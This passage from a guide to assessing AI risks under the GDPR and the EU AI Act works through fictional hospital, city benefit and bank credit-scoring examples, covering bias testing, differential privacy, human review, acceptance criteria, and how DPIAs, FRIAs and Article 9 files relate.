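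The measure has to address the cause of the problem, so more letters would help little if the model's design were at fault. The EDPS gives the example of COMPAS, a US system for predicting reoffending that was biased against African American defendants, partly because its model wrongly assumed a linear relationship between some features and the prediction. Deleting a sensitive feature may not work either, because another feature, such as a postcode, can act as a proxy for it.

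To test the effect, the hospital compares error rates between groups on letters not used in training. The EDPS lists several measures of fairness, including equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equal calibration (whether predicted probabilities match actual outcomes in each group). An imperfect system generally can't satisfy all three if the groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, so before testing, the hospital should choose the measure that most directly reflects the harm. Here that is the false negative rate, the share of necessary instructions that the tool leaves out. If every test letter needs exactly one instruction, this equals the share of drafts that omit it.

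Before retraining, the hospital found 30 omissions in 1,000 drafts for patients with interpreters. Suppose it finds 15 in another 1,000 afterwards. The rate has fallen from 3% to 1.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points. The retraining probably helped, though perhaps only slightly.

It may also have a cost for other patients. If their error rate rises from 1% to 1.1%, the yearly figures change as follows:

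| Patients | Drafts a year | Faulty before | Faulty after |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an interpreter | 2,000 | 60 | 30 |
| Others | 18,000 | 180 | 198 |
| Total | 20,000 | 240 | 228 |

This looks like a good trade, because the total falls and the group that was worse off gains most. But the hospital has accepted worse results for 18 other letters a year, and the register should record that.

### Disclosure of training data

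For the risk that a model reveals personal data from its training set, the EDPS suggests using less personal data, replacing exact details with broader ones, adding noise, or training partly on artificial data. Broader details can lower both the likelihood and the severity of harm. A letter that gives an age band and "a heart condition" is harder to link to a person and less harmful if someone does, but the model also learns less from it.

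Another suggestion is a filter that stops a model from repeating its training text word for word. The EDPS cites a paper on this technique whose title warns of "a false sense of privacy". In the hospital, for example, a model that can't copy a sentence can still paraphrase the diagnosis in it.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. The EDPS describes it as controlled randomness in the training data, though developers often add the noise during training instead. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results:

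P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. If ε is 0, the data make no difference, so the model can learn nothing from them. A larger ε gives a weaker privacy guarantee.

The same limit applies to how much an attacker can learn about whether someone's data were used. Seeing the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. The table shows the effect on an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a patient's letters were in the training set.

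| ε | e^ε | Most the attacker can believe afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

The hospital therefore learns little from a supplier's claim that its model "uses differential privacy" unless it also knows the value of ε. When ε is 8, the guarantee alone rules out almost nothing, although real attacks may be much less successful than the bound allows. Many training methods also add a second number, δ (delta), a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. It should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data.

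The hospital also has to ask what counts as one person's data. If the guarantee covers a single letter with an ε of 0.5 and a patient has 12 letters in the training set, the basic guarantee for that patient is weaker, with an ε of 12 × 0.5 = 6.

Epsilon doesn't limit what the model reveals about people in general. If the model learns from thousands of letters that a certain drug is given only for HIV, anyone who knows that a patient takes the drug can infer the diagnosis, whether or not that patient's letters were used. Epsilon also doesn't protect the original letters on the server, the records that the tool searches, or the doctor's dictation.

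The main drawback is a loss of accuracy, which tends to fall mostly on small groups. A method that limits each person's influence on the model makes it harder to learn from the few patients who have a rare disease or use an interpreter, so it can undo part of the work on bias. Article 9(4) of the AI Act requires providers to consider such interactions. The hospital should test both risks again on the final model rather than test each measure on its own.

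To test whether the change reduces disclosure, the hospital has to repeat the attacks. Before the change, 4 of 200 attempts succeeded, which gave an estimated 26% chance of a successful extraction each year. If another 200 attempts all fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% per attempt, and the yearly chance, calculated the same way, could still be as high as 23%. If 2,000 attempts all fail, the bound falls to 0.15% and the yearly figure to about 4%. The hospital needs the larger test before it can claim much of a reduction, and the claim would cover only the attacks it tried.

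### Uncritical reliance on outputs

People may also trust a system too much. The EDPS gives the example of a diagnostic tool that outputs a probability of disease, where doctors read 0.8 as "has it" and 0.2 as "doesn't". It recommends clear documentation, training, regular audits of how people interpret the results, and techniques that show which factors drove an output. To address inaccurate outputs, it also recommends human review, which it says reduces the chance of errors, but it gives no evidence of how many errors reviewers catch.

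Human reviewers may not catch bias. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals were as likely to follow advice from a system that discriminated as from one programmed to be fair. This may be because a reviewer sees one case at a time, while bias may show only across hundreds. Human review is a more plausible control for errors visible in a single case, such as a wrong name.

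Even there, the effect of review has to be measured. Review makes an error less likely to reach a patient but doesn't change the tool's error rate. The hospital's doctors caught 30 of 50 planted errors (60%). If a new screen shows the relevant part of the dictation beside each sentence and doctors then catch 40 of 50 (80%), the expected number of uncaught mix-ups falls from 8 a year to 4, at a rate of one mix-up per 1,000 drafts.

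These figures probably overstate how well the doctors catch errors. A test with an error in every few drafts keeps people alert, while a doctor who sees 999 correct names in a row may stop checking. A better test would be to plant errors rarely and unannounced over several months, with a safeguard that stops any planted error from reaching a patient. The hospital should also count how often doctors change drafts that were right.

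A second reviewer catches fewer additional errors than you would expect if the two reviewers missed errors independently. Two doctors who each catch 60% of errors would then catch 84% together (1 − 0.4²), but an error that looks plausible to one is likely to look plausible to the other. For some biometric identification systems, the AI Act nevertheless normally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it (Teichmann, *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*).

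Spending two extra minutes reviewing each of 20,000 drafts a year adds 667 hours of work. If the hospital doesn't provide those hours, the doctors won't do the review.

### When a measure creates a new risk

The hospital could test for bias against patients who need interpreters because its booking system already records who they are. It holds no data on ethnic origin, so it can't test whether drafts are worse for some ethnic groups. To find out, it would have to collect sensitive data that thieves could steal or staff could misuse.

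The GDPR generally prohibits processing such data, and the EDPB expects the controller to identify and justify the reason for lifting the prohibition. Collecting the data is also a new threat and needs its own row in the register. If the hospital asks 2,000 volunteers for their ethnic origin and estimates a 1% chance of a leak during the test, the expected number of people exposed is 20, though a leak would probably expose all 2,000 at once. The hospital weighs this risk against the possibility that a group of patients is getting worse letters without anyone knowing.

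There is no formula for deciding this, but the hospital can make the new risk much smaller. It can collect the data from a sample of patients instead of all of them, store the data apart from the medical records, give only the testers access, and delete the data after the test. It could also start with data it already has, although a proxy such as the need for an interpreter misses patients who speak the local language fluently.

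Synthetic training data are another example. They can keep real patients' records out of the training set, but an attacker may still be able to work out whose records were used to generate them, so the EDPS advises combining them with other protections.

### Acceptance criteria

An organisation has to set its acceptance criterion before it scores the risks, or it will fit the criterion to the scores. If the hospital sets its limit after learning that six patients a year will have a diagnosis disclosed, a limit of ten will seem reasonable.

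The EDPS mentions an organisation's "risk appetite and tolerance" as possible criteria. Here other people bear the harm, so those terms fit less well than they would for a company risking its own money. Schuett argues that the AI Act limits the risk a provider may accept, whatever its appetite. He uses the ISO/IEC Guide 51 definition of an acceptable risk as one that people accept in a given context based on society's current values.

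The criterion also has to fit the scoring rule. Under the hospital's matrix, a criterion of "no very high risks" would prevent it from ever launching, however rare it made missed cancer treatment. A better criterion would be:

> We adopted these criteria on 1 March 2027, before scoring any risk. "Low" and "medium" risks may stay. A "high" risk may stay only if we have made every feasible design change and explained why we rejected each further measure. A "very high" risk may stay only if it also has a likelihood of level 1 and tests show fewer serious omissions than in typed letters. If any "high" or "very high" risk remains, we consult the data protection authority before launch. We never accept unlawful discrimination, whatever its score. Together, the remaining risks may seriously harm no more than five patients a year.

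The analysis compares the tool with typed letters because patients already face a risk without the tool. It compares omissions because missed cancer treatments are too rare to compare directly. With one missed treatment every two years, even a full year of use would provide almost no evidence about their rate.

The last sentence of the criterion is there because Article 9(5) also covers the overall risk. Ten threats that each give a patient a 0.1% chance of serious harm a year may each look tolerable. If they are independent, together they give the patient a yearly chance of 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%, which is about 100 people among 10,000 patients.

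### What the law asks before launch

Several legal tests apply to what remains, and passing one doesn't mean passing the others.

| Test | Question | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Residual risk (AI Act, Article 9) | Is each remaining risk acceptable, and all of them together? | If not, the provider reduces the risk further or stops |
| Prior consultation (GDPR, Article 36) | Does a high risk remain that the controller can't reasonably mitigate? | If so, the controller consults the authority before starting |
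| Necessity (GDPR, Article 35) | Does the processing achieve its purpose, and is there no less intrusive way? | If not, the controller changes or abandons it |
| Proportionality (GDPR, Article 35) | Do the benefits justify the effect on people's rights? | If not, the controller changes or abandons it |

Article 9 has no explicit rule that a provider must stop if it can't make the risk acceptable. Schuett infers one from the process, and the requirement that the risk be acceptable is hard to read any other way.

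Prior consultation is required when the remaining risk is high, even if the organisation finds that risk acceptable. A high remaining risk doesn't by itself prohibit the processing. The hospital might accept the risk of missed cancer treatment because typed letters are worse, but it would still have to consult. It could argue that a risk it labelled "very high" isn't a "high risk" under the GDPR, but it would have trouble explaining the difference to an authority.

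The EDPS states that if an EU institution can't mitigate the risks by reasonable means, it has to find a different solution and, in that case, consult the EDPS. This probably means that the institution should consult if it still wants to go ahead with the system, since it would have little to consult about if it had already dropped it.

Processing with a low risk score still has to pass the tests of necessity and proportionality. A school that takes attendance by facial recognition could have encrypted templates, excellent accuracy, daily deletion and only low risks in its register. But a teacher with a list of names can take attendance without scanning any child's face, so the processing is unnecessary.

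The EDPB treats necessity as a precondition for proportionality. It asks for evidence that the processing "demonstrably works as intended" and for the alternatives the controller considered. An AI tool that nobody has tested can't meet this standard, however harmless it seems. To assess proportionality, the controller weighs the benefits to the people concerned, to itself and to society against the disadvantages for people's rights.

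The EDPB's template places these two tests before the additional mitigations, but the controller should repeat them afterwards because a mitigation can change their results. For example, collecting patients' ethnic origin makes the hospital's processing more intrusive, and a privacy method that ruins the drafts makes the processing less useful.

### The dispute over "acceptable"

There are two views of how far a provider must reduce a risk before it can call the remainder acceptable. On the strict view, it must go as far as technology allows, while on the reasonableness view, it must do what is reasonable given the costs and benefits. The difference matters when a further measure is possible but expensive. Suppose a better search function costs €15,000 a year and cuts the hospital tool's disclosures from six patients a year to two. Rebuilding the whole system would then cut them from two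 to one, but would cost €400,000 a year. The provider must do both on the strict view, but can probably stop after the search function on the reasonableness view.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argue that providers should reduce risks as far as is reasonable. They wrote about the Commission's original proposal, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and the amendments from Parliament and Council. Their main evidence comes from medical device regulation. In 2010 the Commission objected to a standard that let manufacturers consider costs, and the standard's European version then excluded economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices reported that they no longer knew where risk reduction should stop. Some consultants advised manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document.

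A rule that nobody can follow literally encourages people to hide their reasoning. There is always one more measure to try, and most measures have drawbacks besides their cost. Lower speed limits would save lives but make roads less useful, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out. The public may also lose a beneficial system if safety measures make it too expensive.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino also set out the case against their own view. Reasonableness requires someone to weigh harm to one person against benefit to another. Courts find this hard even with evidence of what happened, while a provider has to do it before anyone has used the system and profits from a lenient answer. A strict rule at least makes clear that saving money is no excuse.

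The proposed compromise is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), under which an organisation may refuse a measure only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The disproportion has to be greater when the risk is more serious. For the hospital, spending €400,000 might well be grossly disproportionate if it spares one patient a disclosure, but it might not be if it prevents one death.

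Schuett, who also worked from the draft, reads "acceptable" to mean that the benefits must outweigh the risks, perhaps by a clear margin. He adds that this involves difficult value judgements, and that neither the Act nor the literature provides a threshold.

The final Act doesn't fully adopt either side's wording. It replaces "as far as possible" with "in as far as technically feasible", a phrase from Parliament's amendments. It omits Parliament's requirement that the provider "reasonably" judge the risk acceptable, but it limits the whole article to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate. It also requires "appropriate and targeted" measures.

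Teichmann reads the final text as ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). This is a workable interpretation, but Article 9 does not contain the test of gross disproportion. The wording supports the strict view more strongly on design changes, which the Act requires as far as "technically feasible", with no mention of cost. It supports the reasonableness view more strongly on controls, which the Act requires only "where appropriate", and on the scope of the article as a whole.

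Both sides agree that a provider can't accept an intolerable risk because reducing it would be expensive. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that a system can remain unacceptable even after its provider has done everything possible. Until a court or the coming standard settles the dispute, a provider can protect itself under either reading by listing every measure it rejected, with the measure's cost, its expected effect and the reason for rejecting it. The hospital can do the same in its DPIA.

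### Who may accept a risk for other people

A lawyer who thinks in terms of rights may find the idea of accepting a risk strange. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls it the language of product safety, not of a bill of rights. A manufacturer may accept that a few toasters will fail, but accepting that a few people will suffer discrimination sounds wrong. Teichmann thinks remaining bias would probably be unacceptable if it produced systematic discrimination, because it would conflict with the right to non-discrimination. The hospital's criteria exclude unlawful discrimination for the same reason.

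For other harms, somebody has to decide whether to proceed. The EDPB requires a responsible official, such as the managing director, to formally approve the DPIA. The data protection officer advises, and the controller records how it acted on the advice. This division is sound because a data protection officer who approved the risk could no longer criticise the decision independently. The project team shouldn't approve the risk either, since its members want to launch.

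The director who signs the decision answers for it, but the patients may not agree with it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that technology companies and standards bodies have the legitimacy to decide what risk is acceptable, and quote the Commission's view that this is "an eminently political responsibility". They describe how Google announced in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the AI risk it was willing to take, in order to keep up with OpenAI. They concede that the old level may have been too cautious, but argue that competition was a poor reason to change it.

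They recommend input from affected groups and guidance from public regulators. Parliament's draft of Article 9 would have involved external stakeholders where relevant, but the final article doesn't mention them.

The GDPR requires the hospital to seek patients' views where appropriate, and the best time is before it fixes its criteria. A patient panel can say whether a leaked diagnosis is worse than a letter that arrives two weeks late, though it can't judge whether an ε of 3 is adequate. The panel should include former patients too. Its agreement wouldn't bind other patients or make an unlawful system lawful. If the director overrules the panel, the hospital should record why.

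### When to repeat the analysis

A decision to proceed applies only to the system and conditions that the organisation assessed. Schuett thinks the repeated process in Article 9 needs at least two rounds, one during development and one before deployment. The GDPR calls for a review when the risk changes, and the controller will notice a change only if it monitors the risk.

A calendar date alone is a poor trigger, because a supplier can replace a model the day after the annual review. The hospital should repeat the affected parts of its analysis when:

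- the model, its instructions, its data sources or its permissions change;
- a new group of users or patients starts to depend on the tool, or staff use it for a new purpose;
- a control fails, or its test results fall below the level that the hospital credited;
- a patient suffers harm, or nearly does, in a way that the register doesn't cover;
- researchers publish an attack that the hospital hasn't tried;
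- monitoring shows that errors or input data have changed.

Retraining, which the EDPS recommends as a remedy for data drift, counts as a change to the model.

The hospital should decide in advance how many omissions in a monthly sample will trigger a review. It accepted an omission rate of 1%, so a sample of 500 drafts should contain about five. If the threshold is 12 or more, a review will be triggered in about 0.5% of months if the true rate is still 1%, and in about four months out of five if it rises to 3%. The hospital should sample drafts for patients with interpreters separately, because a rise among 10% of patients could easily go unnoticed in the total.

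The plan should also name someone who can switch the tool off during the review. Otherwise, patients will keep receiving letters even though the reasons for proceeding no longer hold.

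## Using one analysis for several legal documents

An organisation that has decided to proceed must still put its analysis into the form each law requires. The hospital's letter-drafting tool needs a DPIA but probably no FRIA, because Annex III of the AI Act doesn't list the drafting of medical letters. A city that buys software to assess housing benefit claims needs both, because Annex III covers systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The city's supplier also needs a risk management file under Article 9.

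The city and its supplier can share much of the work, since each of these documents needs to describe the system and how it could harm people. But the documents have different authors, scopes and readers, so none can replace the others.

### The three documents compared

"Article 9 file" is a convenient name for the provider's record of its risk management system. The Act doesn't use the term, but it requires the provider to document that system and describe it in the product's technical documentation.

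| | DPIA | FRIA | Article 9 file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Controller | Deployer | Provider |
| Subject | A processing operation | One deployer's use of a system | A product, for all its customers |
| Trigger | Processing likely to result in a high risk | First use of an Annex III system by a deployer under the duty | Any high-risk system the provider markets or puts into service |
| Timing | Before processing starts; review when the risk changes | Before first use; update when an element changes | During development, then throughout the system's life |
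| Whose rights | Mainly the people whose data the controller processes | People and groups the use is likely to affect | Anyone whose health, safety or fundamental rights the system could harm |
| Readers | The data protection authority, if it asks or the controller consults it | The market surveillance authority, which the deployer must notify | Authorities on request, and any outside body that certifies the product |

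A supplier that sells to 40 cities keeps one Article 9 file for its product, while each city writes its own FRIA. A city's DPIA may be broader than its FRIA in one respect, because it can cover all processing of housing benefit, including payments and paper forms that involve no AI.

Public bodies must also register their use of an Annex III system in an EU database, with summaries of the FRIA and the DPIA. The city should therefore write both documents assuming that claimants may read the summaries.

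In *A view from Brussels*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, EDPB legal officer Gintarė Pažereckaitė explains that an organisation that needs a FRIA most likely needs a DPIA too, but that the reverse isn't necessarily true (Roccia, 2026). The hospital, for example, needs a DPIA but not a FRIA. One organisation may also have to produce all three documents, as the city would if it had the software built to order and put it into service under its own name, because it would then be the provider as well as the deployer.

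### Provisions that allow reuse

The AI Act links the documents in four places:

- Under Article 9(10), a provider that must already manage risks under another EU law may combine the two procedures. It is unclear whether a DPIA counts as such a procedure, but a supplier that trains its model on personal data can in any case keep one register for both purposes.
- Under Article 26(9), a deployer that has to carry out a DPIA must use the information the provider supplies under Article 13, mainly the instructions for use.
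- Under Article 27(2), reproduced in *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, a deployer may in similar cases rely on earlier FRIAs or on the provider's existing impact assessments.
- Under Article 27(4), in the original wording that the European Commission published, the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA if the DPIA already meets one of the FRIA's requirements. Since the July 2026 amendment, the deployer may also refer to the DPIA or copy parts of it.

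Deployers could abuse the phrase "similar cases". If two cities use the same version of the software, but one has caseworkers review every refusal and the other sends refusals automatically, the first city's FRIA is a poor guide to the risks for the second city's claimants. The second city could reuse the description of the software and the list of threats, but it needs its own estimates.

The law firm Freshfields reads the Act as allowing one assessment for both the FRIA and the DPIA, as long as it addresses the relevant aspects of each law (*EU AI Act unpacked 6 fundamental rights impact assessment*). DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, has built a form for this, the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*. It starts with a common description of the processing and the AI system, then has separate sections on whether the organisation needs a DPIA and whether it needs a FRIA.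 Combining the documents reduces repetition, but the form is still 64 pages long.

### What to share and what to write separately

The simplest arrangement is for the city to keep one register of risks and use it to fill in both of its documents. Each row contains the scenario, the people affected, the severity, the likelihood, the controls and the evidence. Two extra columns show whether the people affected are data subjects and whether the city or the supplier can reduce the risk.

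Suppose the software wrongly recommends refusing a claim, and a family loses its flat. The claimant's lodger could lose his home too. The claimant is a data subject, but the city holds no data about the lodger. He still belongs in the FRIA, because Article 27 covers anyone the use is likely to affect. A DPIA that considers only data subjects would leave him out, and so would a FRIA that copied its list of affected people.

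Some parts of each document can't be copied from the others. The tests of necessity and proportionality appear only in the DPIA, and the FRIA must include the period and frequency of use and a plan for handling complaints. The Article 9 file contains test results and design decisions that the city may never see. It omits risks that no design choice can reduce, such as those created by a city council's decision to halve the number of caseworkers.

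Risk levels are the most dangerous part of a risk analysis to copy. A supplier's "medium" rating depends on the supplier's scales, customers and acceptance criterion, which may all differ from the city's. The city should reuse the evidence behind the rating but score the risk again.

Each document should state which version of the register it is based on. Otherwise the city may update its FRIA after the model changes and forget that the DPIA still describes the old model.

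### The EDPB's DPIA template

The EDPB adopted its template on 10 March 2026 and opened it for consultation until 9 June. The form has seven sections, numbered 0 to 6. The table shows what each could contribute to the city's FRIA.

| Section | What the controller records | Use in the FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Overview | Controller, processors, dates, assessment team, reasons for the DPIA, scope | Period of use |
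| 1 Description | Data, purposes, data flows, assets, codes of conduct | The process in which the city uses the system |
| 2 Analysis | Legal basis, retention, data quality, existing measures | Some of the human oversight |
| 3 Necessity and proportionality | Threats from normal operation, then both tests | Some of the specific risks |
| 4 Risk assessment | Threats from failures and attacks, method, risk levels, further measures | More of the risks, and some of the response if they occur |
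| 5 Involvement | The data protection officer's advice and the views of data subjects | No matching item |
| 6 Decision | One of four outcomes | No matching item |

The controller sets out its own method in field 4.1.b, including its scales, how it ranks risks and the levels it accepts. The hospital could paste in the scoring rule and acceptance criteria it adopted on 1 March 2027. Readers need this field to interpret the levels in the next table.

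The EDPB states that controllers may use any DPIA methodology, and that the template is one way to record the minimum they should always document. An annex to the explainer links to guidance from 17 national authorities. A single compulsory method would have forced many organisations to abandon methods their own authorities recommend. The law firm Reed Smith calls the choice to leave the method open pragmatic, since agreeing on one method across more than 30 jurisdictions would be politically and technically difficult.

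This makes it easy to check that a DPIA is complete, but it doesn't make the results comparable. An organisation could write in field 4.1.b that it accepts every risk below the top level, then fill in every other field correctly. An authority could object to that criterion, but it would have to find the reasons outside the template.

The four outcomes in section 6 are:

- Rejected: the controller must abandon the processing.
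- Consultation: the controller consults the authority because the remaining risks are still high, or because national law requires it.
- Approved: the processing may go ahead, since the remaining risks are acceptable and no national law requires consultation or authorisation.
- Conditionally approved: the processing may go ahead only after the controller has met the conditions it lists.

The consultation option is worded as if "not acceptable" and "still high" meant the same thing, but the hospital's criteria allow some "high" risks to remain under strict conditions. Because those criteria already require consultation in such cases, the hospital can choose this option and use the optional justification field to explain why it considers the risk acceptable. Conditional approval is suitable when a control isn't ready yet. For example, the city could require a caseworker to review each refusal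 before it goes out.

Use of the template is voluntary, *EDPB adopts new DPIA Template* notes (Irish Computer Society, 2026). That may change in practice, because once the template is final, the EDPB expects every national authority either to adopt it as its only template or to treat it as a "meta-template" that national forms must be compatible with. The EDPB appears not to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. *EU AI Act* reports that the Digital Omnibus, which could give a common template and methodology legal force, was still in the legislative process in late October (Fazlioglu, 2026).

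### Criticism in the consultation

Practitioners mostly welcomed a common form, although some complained on LinkedIn that it had taken almost eight years (PPC Land's *EDPB's first-ever DPIA template finally lands but experts want more* (2026)). Their more substantial criticism concerns the order of its sections. Reed Smith objects that controllers record measures before identifying risks. The EDPB partly answers this in its explainer, where it defends some redundancy because the same fact serves different functions in different sections. Reed Smith finds this reason understandable but doesn't think it fully solves the problem.

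CEDPO (2026), the confederation of European data protection officers' organisations, thinks many users will not understand why section 3.1 covers threats from normal operation while section 4.1.a covers threats from failures and attacks. Business teams may see them as the same question asked twice. The explainer gives the reason for the separation, which is worth keeping, but the two lists could appear next to each other.

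CEDPO also asks for:

- a field for the controller's reasons when it rejects the data protection officer's advice;
- a distinction between core fields and those that only complex processing needs;
- a section on when to review the DPIA, with triggers such as a new purpose or a new AI feature;
- a short prompt on AI, with references to AI Act documents so that nobody has to copy them.

The draft already partly covers reviews. It lists a change in the risks of existing processing as a reason to conduct a DPIA, and the controller must explain in the action plan how it will monitor its measures. CEDPO acknowledges the listed reason but wants something more explicit. The request for an AI prompt is stronger, because the form treats a model as one asset among many and has no field for error rates by group. Until the final version appears, the city can add such a field itself.

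The d.pia.lab (2026), a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, recommends closer coordination with assessments under the AI Act and a clearer relationship between the proportionality test and the risk assessment. It also calls for more practical criteria for judging severity, likelihood, acceptance and less intrusive alternatives, and for public repositories of DPIA results.

CEDPO wants the template to remain an adaptable model that works with existing risk frameworks, while the d.pia.lab wants more detailed criteria, which would narrow the choice of method. As a reasonable compromise, the EDPB could publish worked examples of acceptable and unacceptable criteria without prescribing a scale. An organisation that writes "we accept all risks below the top level" could then at least compare its criterion with those examples.

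### The FRIA questionnaire and the joint guidelines

The AI Office published a draft of its FRIA questionnaire on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to the draft, which follows the items in Article 27(1). An explanatory notice explains who must carry out a FRIA and when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations. The AI Office also invited deployers to test the draft on one of their own systems.

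Unlike the EDPB's template, the questionnaire will be compulsory once it is final. The city will have to submit the completed questionnaire to the market surveillance authority and can't send its DPIA instead, even if the DPIA contains all the answers. An online version is due to follow on the Commission's AI Act information platform.

The Commission and the EDPB are also preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, but they are late. In November 2025 the head of the EDPS expected them in early 2026 (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter (2025), in *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). By March an official was promising a consultation draft "in the coming months" (Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). No draft appears to have come out by early December.

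*AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a set of conference slides by Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia, lists the topics planned for the guidelines, including the relationship between the FRIA and the DPIA, responsibility along the supply chain, and bias detection. Roccia reports that the guidelines could allow organisations to cover both assessments in one document. That would confirm Freshfields' assumption, but it is only a forecast. A city that starts now should keep the parts of its analysis separable, so it can move its answers into whichever form the authorities choose.

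### Deriving a FRIA with software

The Act lets the FRIA build on the DPIA but doesn't explain where or how, so researchers have proposed software that would fill in part of a FRIA from an existing DPIA. They compare the information the two documents need, identify the overlap, and record it in an ontology, a formal vocabulary that software can process.

In the city's case, the entry "claimants" could carry the labels "data subject" and "affected group". When an official opens the FRIA, the software puts every entry labelled "affected group" in the right field. If the city later adds a category of claimants, both documents change.

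Software that copies answers from the DPIA into the FRIA would prevent inconsistencies and save typing, but it can't supply what the DPIA never contained, such as the effect on the lodger who loses his home. Filling in most of the form automatically might make such gaps harder to notice, because the form would look finished. The software would be safer if it marked every copied answer and required someone to confirm that the answer is complete for the FRIA's purposes.

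### What the provider and the deployer know

According to recital 93 of the AI Act, risks can come from how people use a system as well as from its design. The provider knows how its model behaves in tests and the deployer knows who will depend on the system's output, so often neither can estimate the likelihood of harm without the other's information.

Suppose the software wrongly recommends refusal for 6% of eligible self-employed claimants, whose income varies, and for 1% of other eligible claimants. Self-employed people made up 10% of the supplier's test cases, so the supplier reports an overall error rate of 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.5%. In the city they make up 30% of eligible claimants, so the error rate there is 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 1% = 2.5%. With 10,000 eligible claimants a year, the city should expect 250 wrong recommendations, compared with 150 at the supplier's rate. If caseworkers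 correct half the errors, 125 people still lose their benefit.

To do this calculation, the city needs the error rates for each group from the supplier. The supplier can't do the calculation without knowing the mix of claimants and how well the caseworkers review recommendations. The table lists what the city should ask for and whether Article 13 requires the supplier to provide it.

| Question for the provider | Required by Article 13? |
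|---|---|
| How accurate is the system, and under what conditions does accuracy fall? | Yes |
| Which uses, including foreseeable misuse, could harm people? | Yes |
| How should staff interpret and oversee its output? | Yes |
| What are the error rates for each relevant group? | When appropriate |
| What data did the provider use for training and testing? | When appropriate |
| Which changes has the provider already planned? | Yes, if it fixed them at the first conformity assessment |
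| Does the model retain personal data, and who tested this? | Not expressly |
| Which risks remain, on what scale, and why did the provider accept them? | Known risks, but not the scale or the reasons |

The last two questions belong in the purchase contract. All the others do too if the city buys before 2 December 2027, when the duties for Annex III systems start to apply, or buys an older product that is exempt from them. If a supplier refuses to hand over its whole Article 9 file because it contains trade secrets, the city can ask for the test results and the list of remaining risks, which matter more to its claimants than the source code.

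The provider needs answers from the deployer too:

- Who will the system affect, in what numbers, and do they include children or other vulnerable people?
- What happens after a recommendation, who can overrule it, and how much time do they have?
- Do the city's data match the specification, for example in how they record irregular income?
- Which other systems will receive the output?
- After launch, how many recommendations did staff or courts overturn, for which groups and in which version?

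Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to monitor the system, inform the provider where relevant, and report serious incidents immediately. Sending complete case files would expose claimants' data for little benefit, so the city should normally send counts and descriptions of errors instead.

A provider has to write most of its Article 9 file before it has customers to ask. It can interview likely buyers, run a pilot, and state its remaining assumptions in the instructions for use. It might assume, for example, that a caseworker spends at least ten minutes on each recommended refusal. If the city's caseworkers have only three minutes, the provider's estimate of the remaining risk doesn't apply there, and the city has to hire more staff, score the risk again, or stop using the recommendations.

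## A worked analysis of a credit-scoring system

This example applies every step to one system, from defining its boundary to making the launch decision. The bank, its supplier and all the figures are fictional.

The bank receives 50,000 applications for home loans a year. Loan officers now decide on them with the help of an old points table. The bank wants to buy a model that estimates each applicant's chance of falling at least three months behind with repayments and automatically refuses anyone whose chance is above 6%. Of the applicants, 40,000 are creditworthy, meaning they would not fall that far behind. Most of these 40,000 have a full credit file, but 4,000 have a "thin" one, with too few past loans and bills to show how they repay. Many of the 4,000 are recent migrants whose credit history is in another country.

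| Creditworthy applicants | Number | Wrongly refused today | Wrongly refused by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit file | 36,000 | 9% (3,240) | 8% (2,880) |
| Thin credit file | 4,000 | 12% (480) | 14% (560) |
| Total | 40,000 | 3,720 | 3,440 |

The model also refuses 6,560 of the 10,000 applicants who aren't creditworthy, so it refuses 10,000 people a year in total. It makes fewer wrongful refusals than the loan officers overall, but more among people with thin files.

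These rates are less certain than they look, because the bank can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It estimated the rates from old loans and from refused applicants who later borrowed elsewhere. The estimates leave out anyone the bank refused who never found another lender.

### Why the case needs three documents

The bank needs a DPIA because it evaluates people automatically and the result decides whether they get a loan. The EDPB template includes this reason as a box to tick. It also lists warning signs from earlier guidance, and the bank would tick at least scoring, large-scale processing, and processing that can prevent someone from getting a contract.

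The bank needs a FRIA even though it provides no public service, because the duty also covers deployers that evaluate creditworthiness, as Freshfields explains. The supplier needs an Article 9 file because credit scoring is an Annex III use. The supplier first markets the model in January 2028, and the bank plans to launch it on 1 April 2028. Both dates fall after the AI Act's duties start to apply, so the exemption for older products does not cover the model.

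Recital 37 of the July 2026 amendment (EUR-Lex) lists bias, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attacks and lack of transparency among the risks specific to AI. The bank can therefore expect the supplier's file to cover the technical aspects of unequal errors and unexplained refusals. But the bank shouldn't count on having a harmonised standard to judge that file against, because the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

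### Boundary, assets and existing controls

The bank writes this boundary statement:

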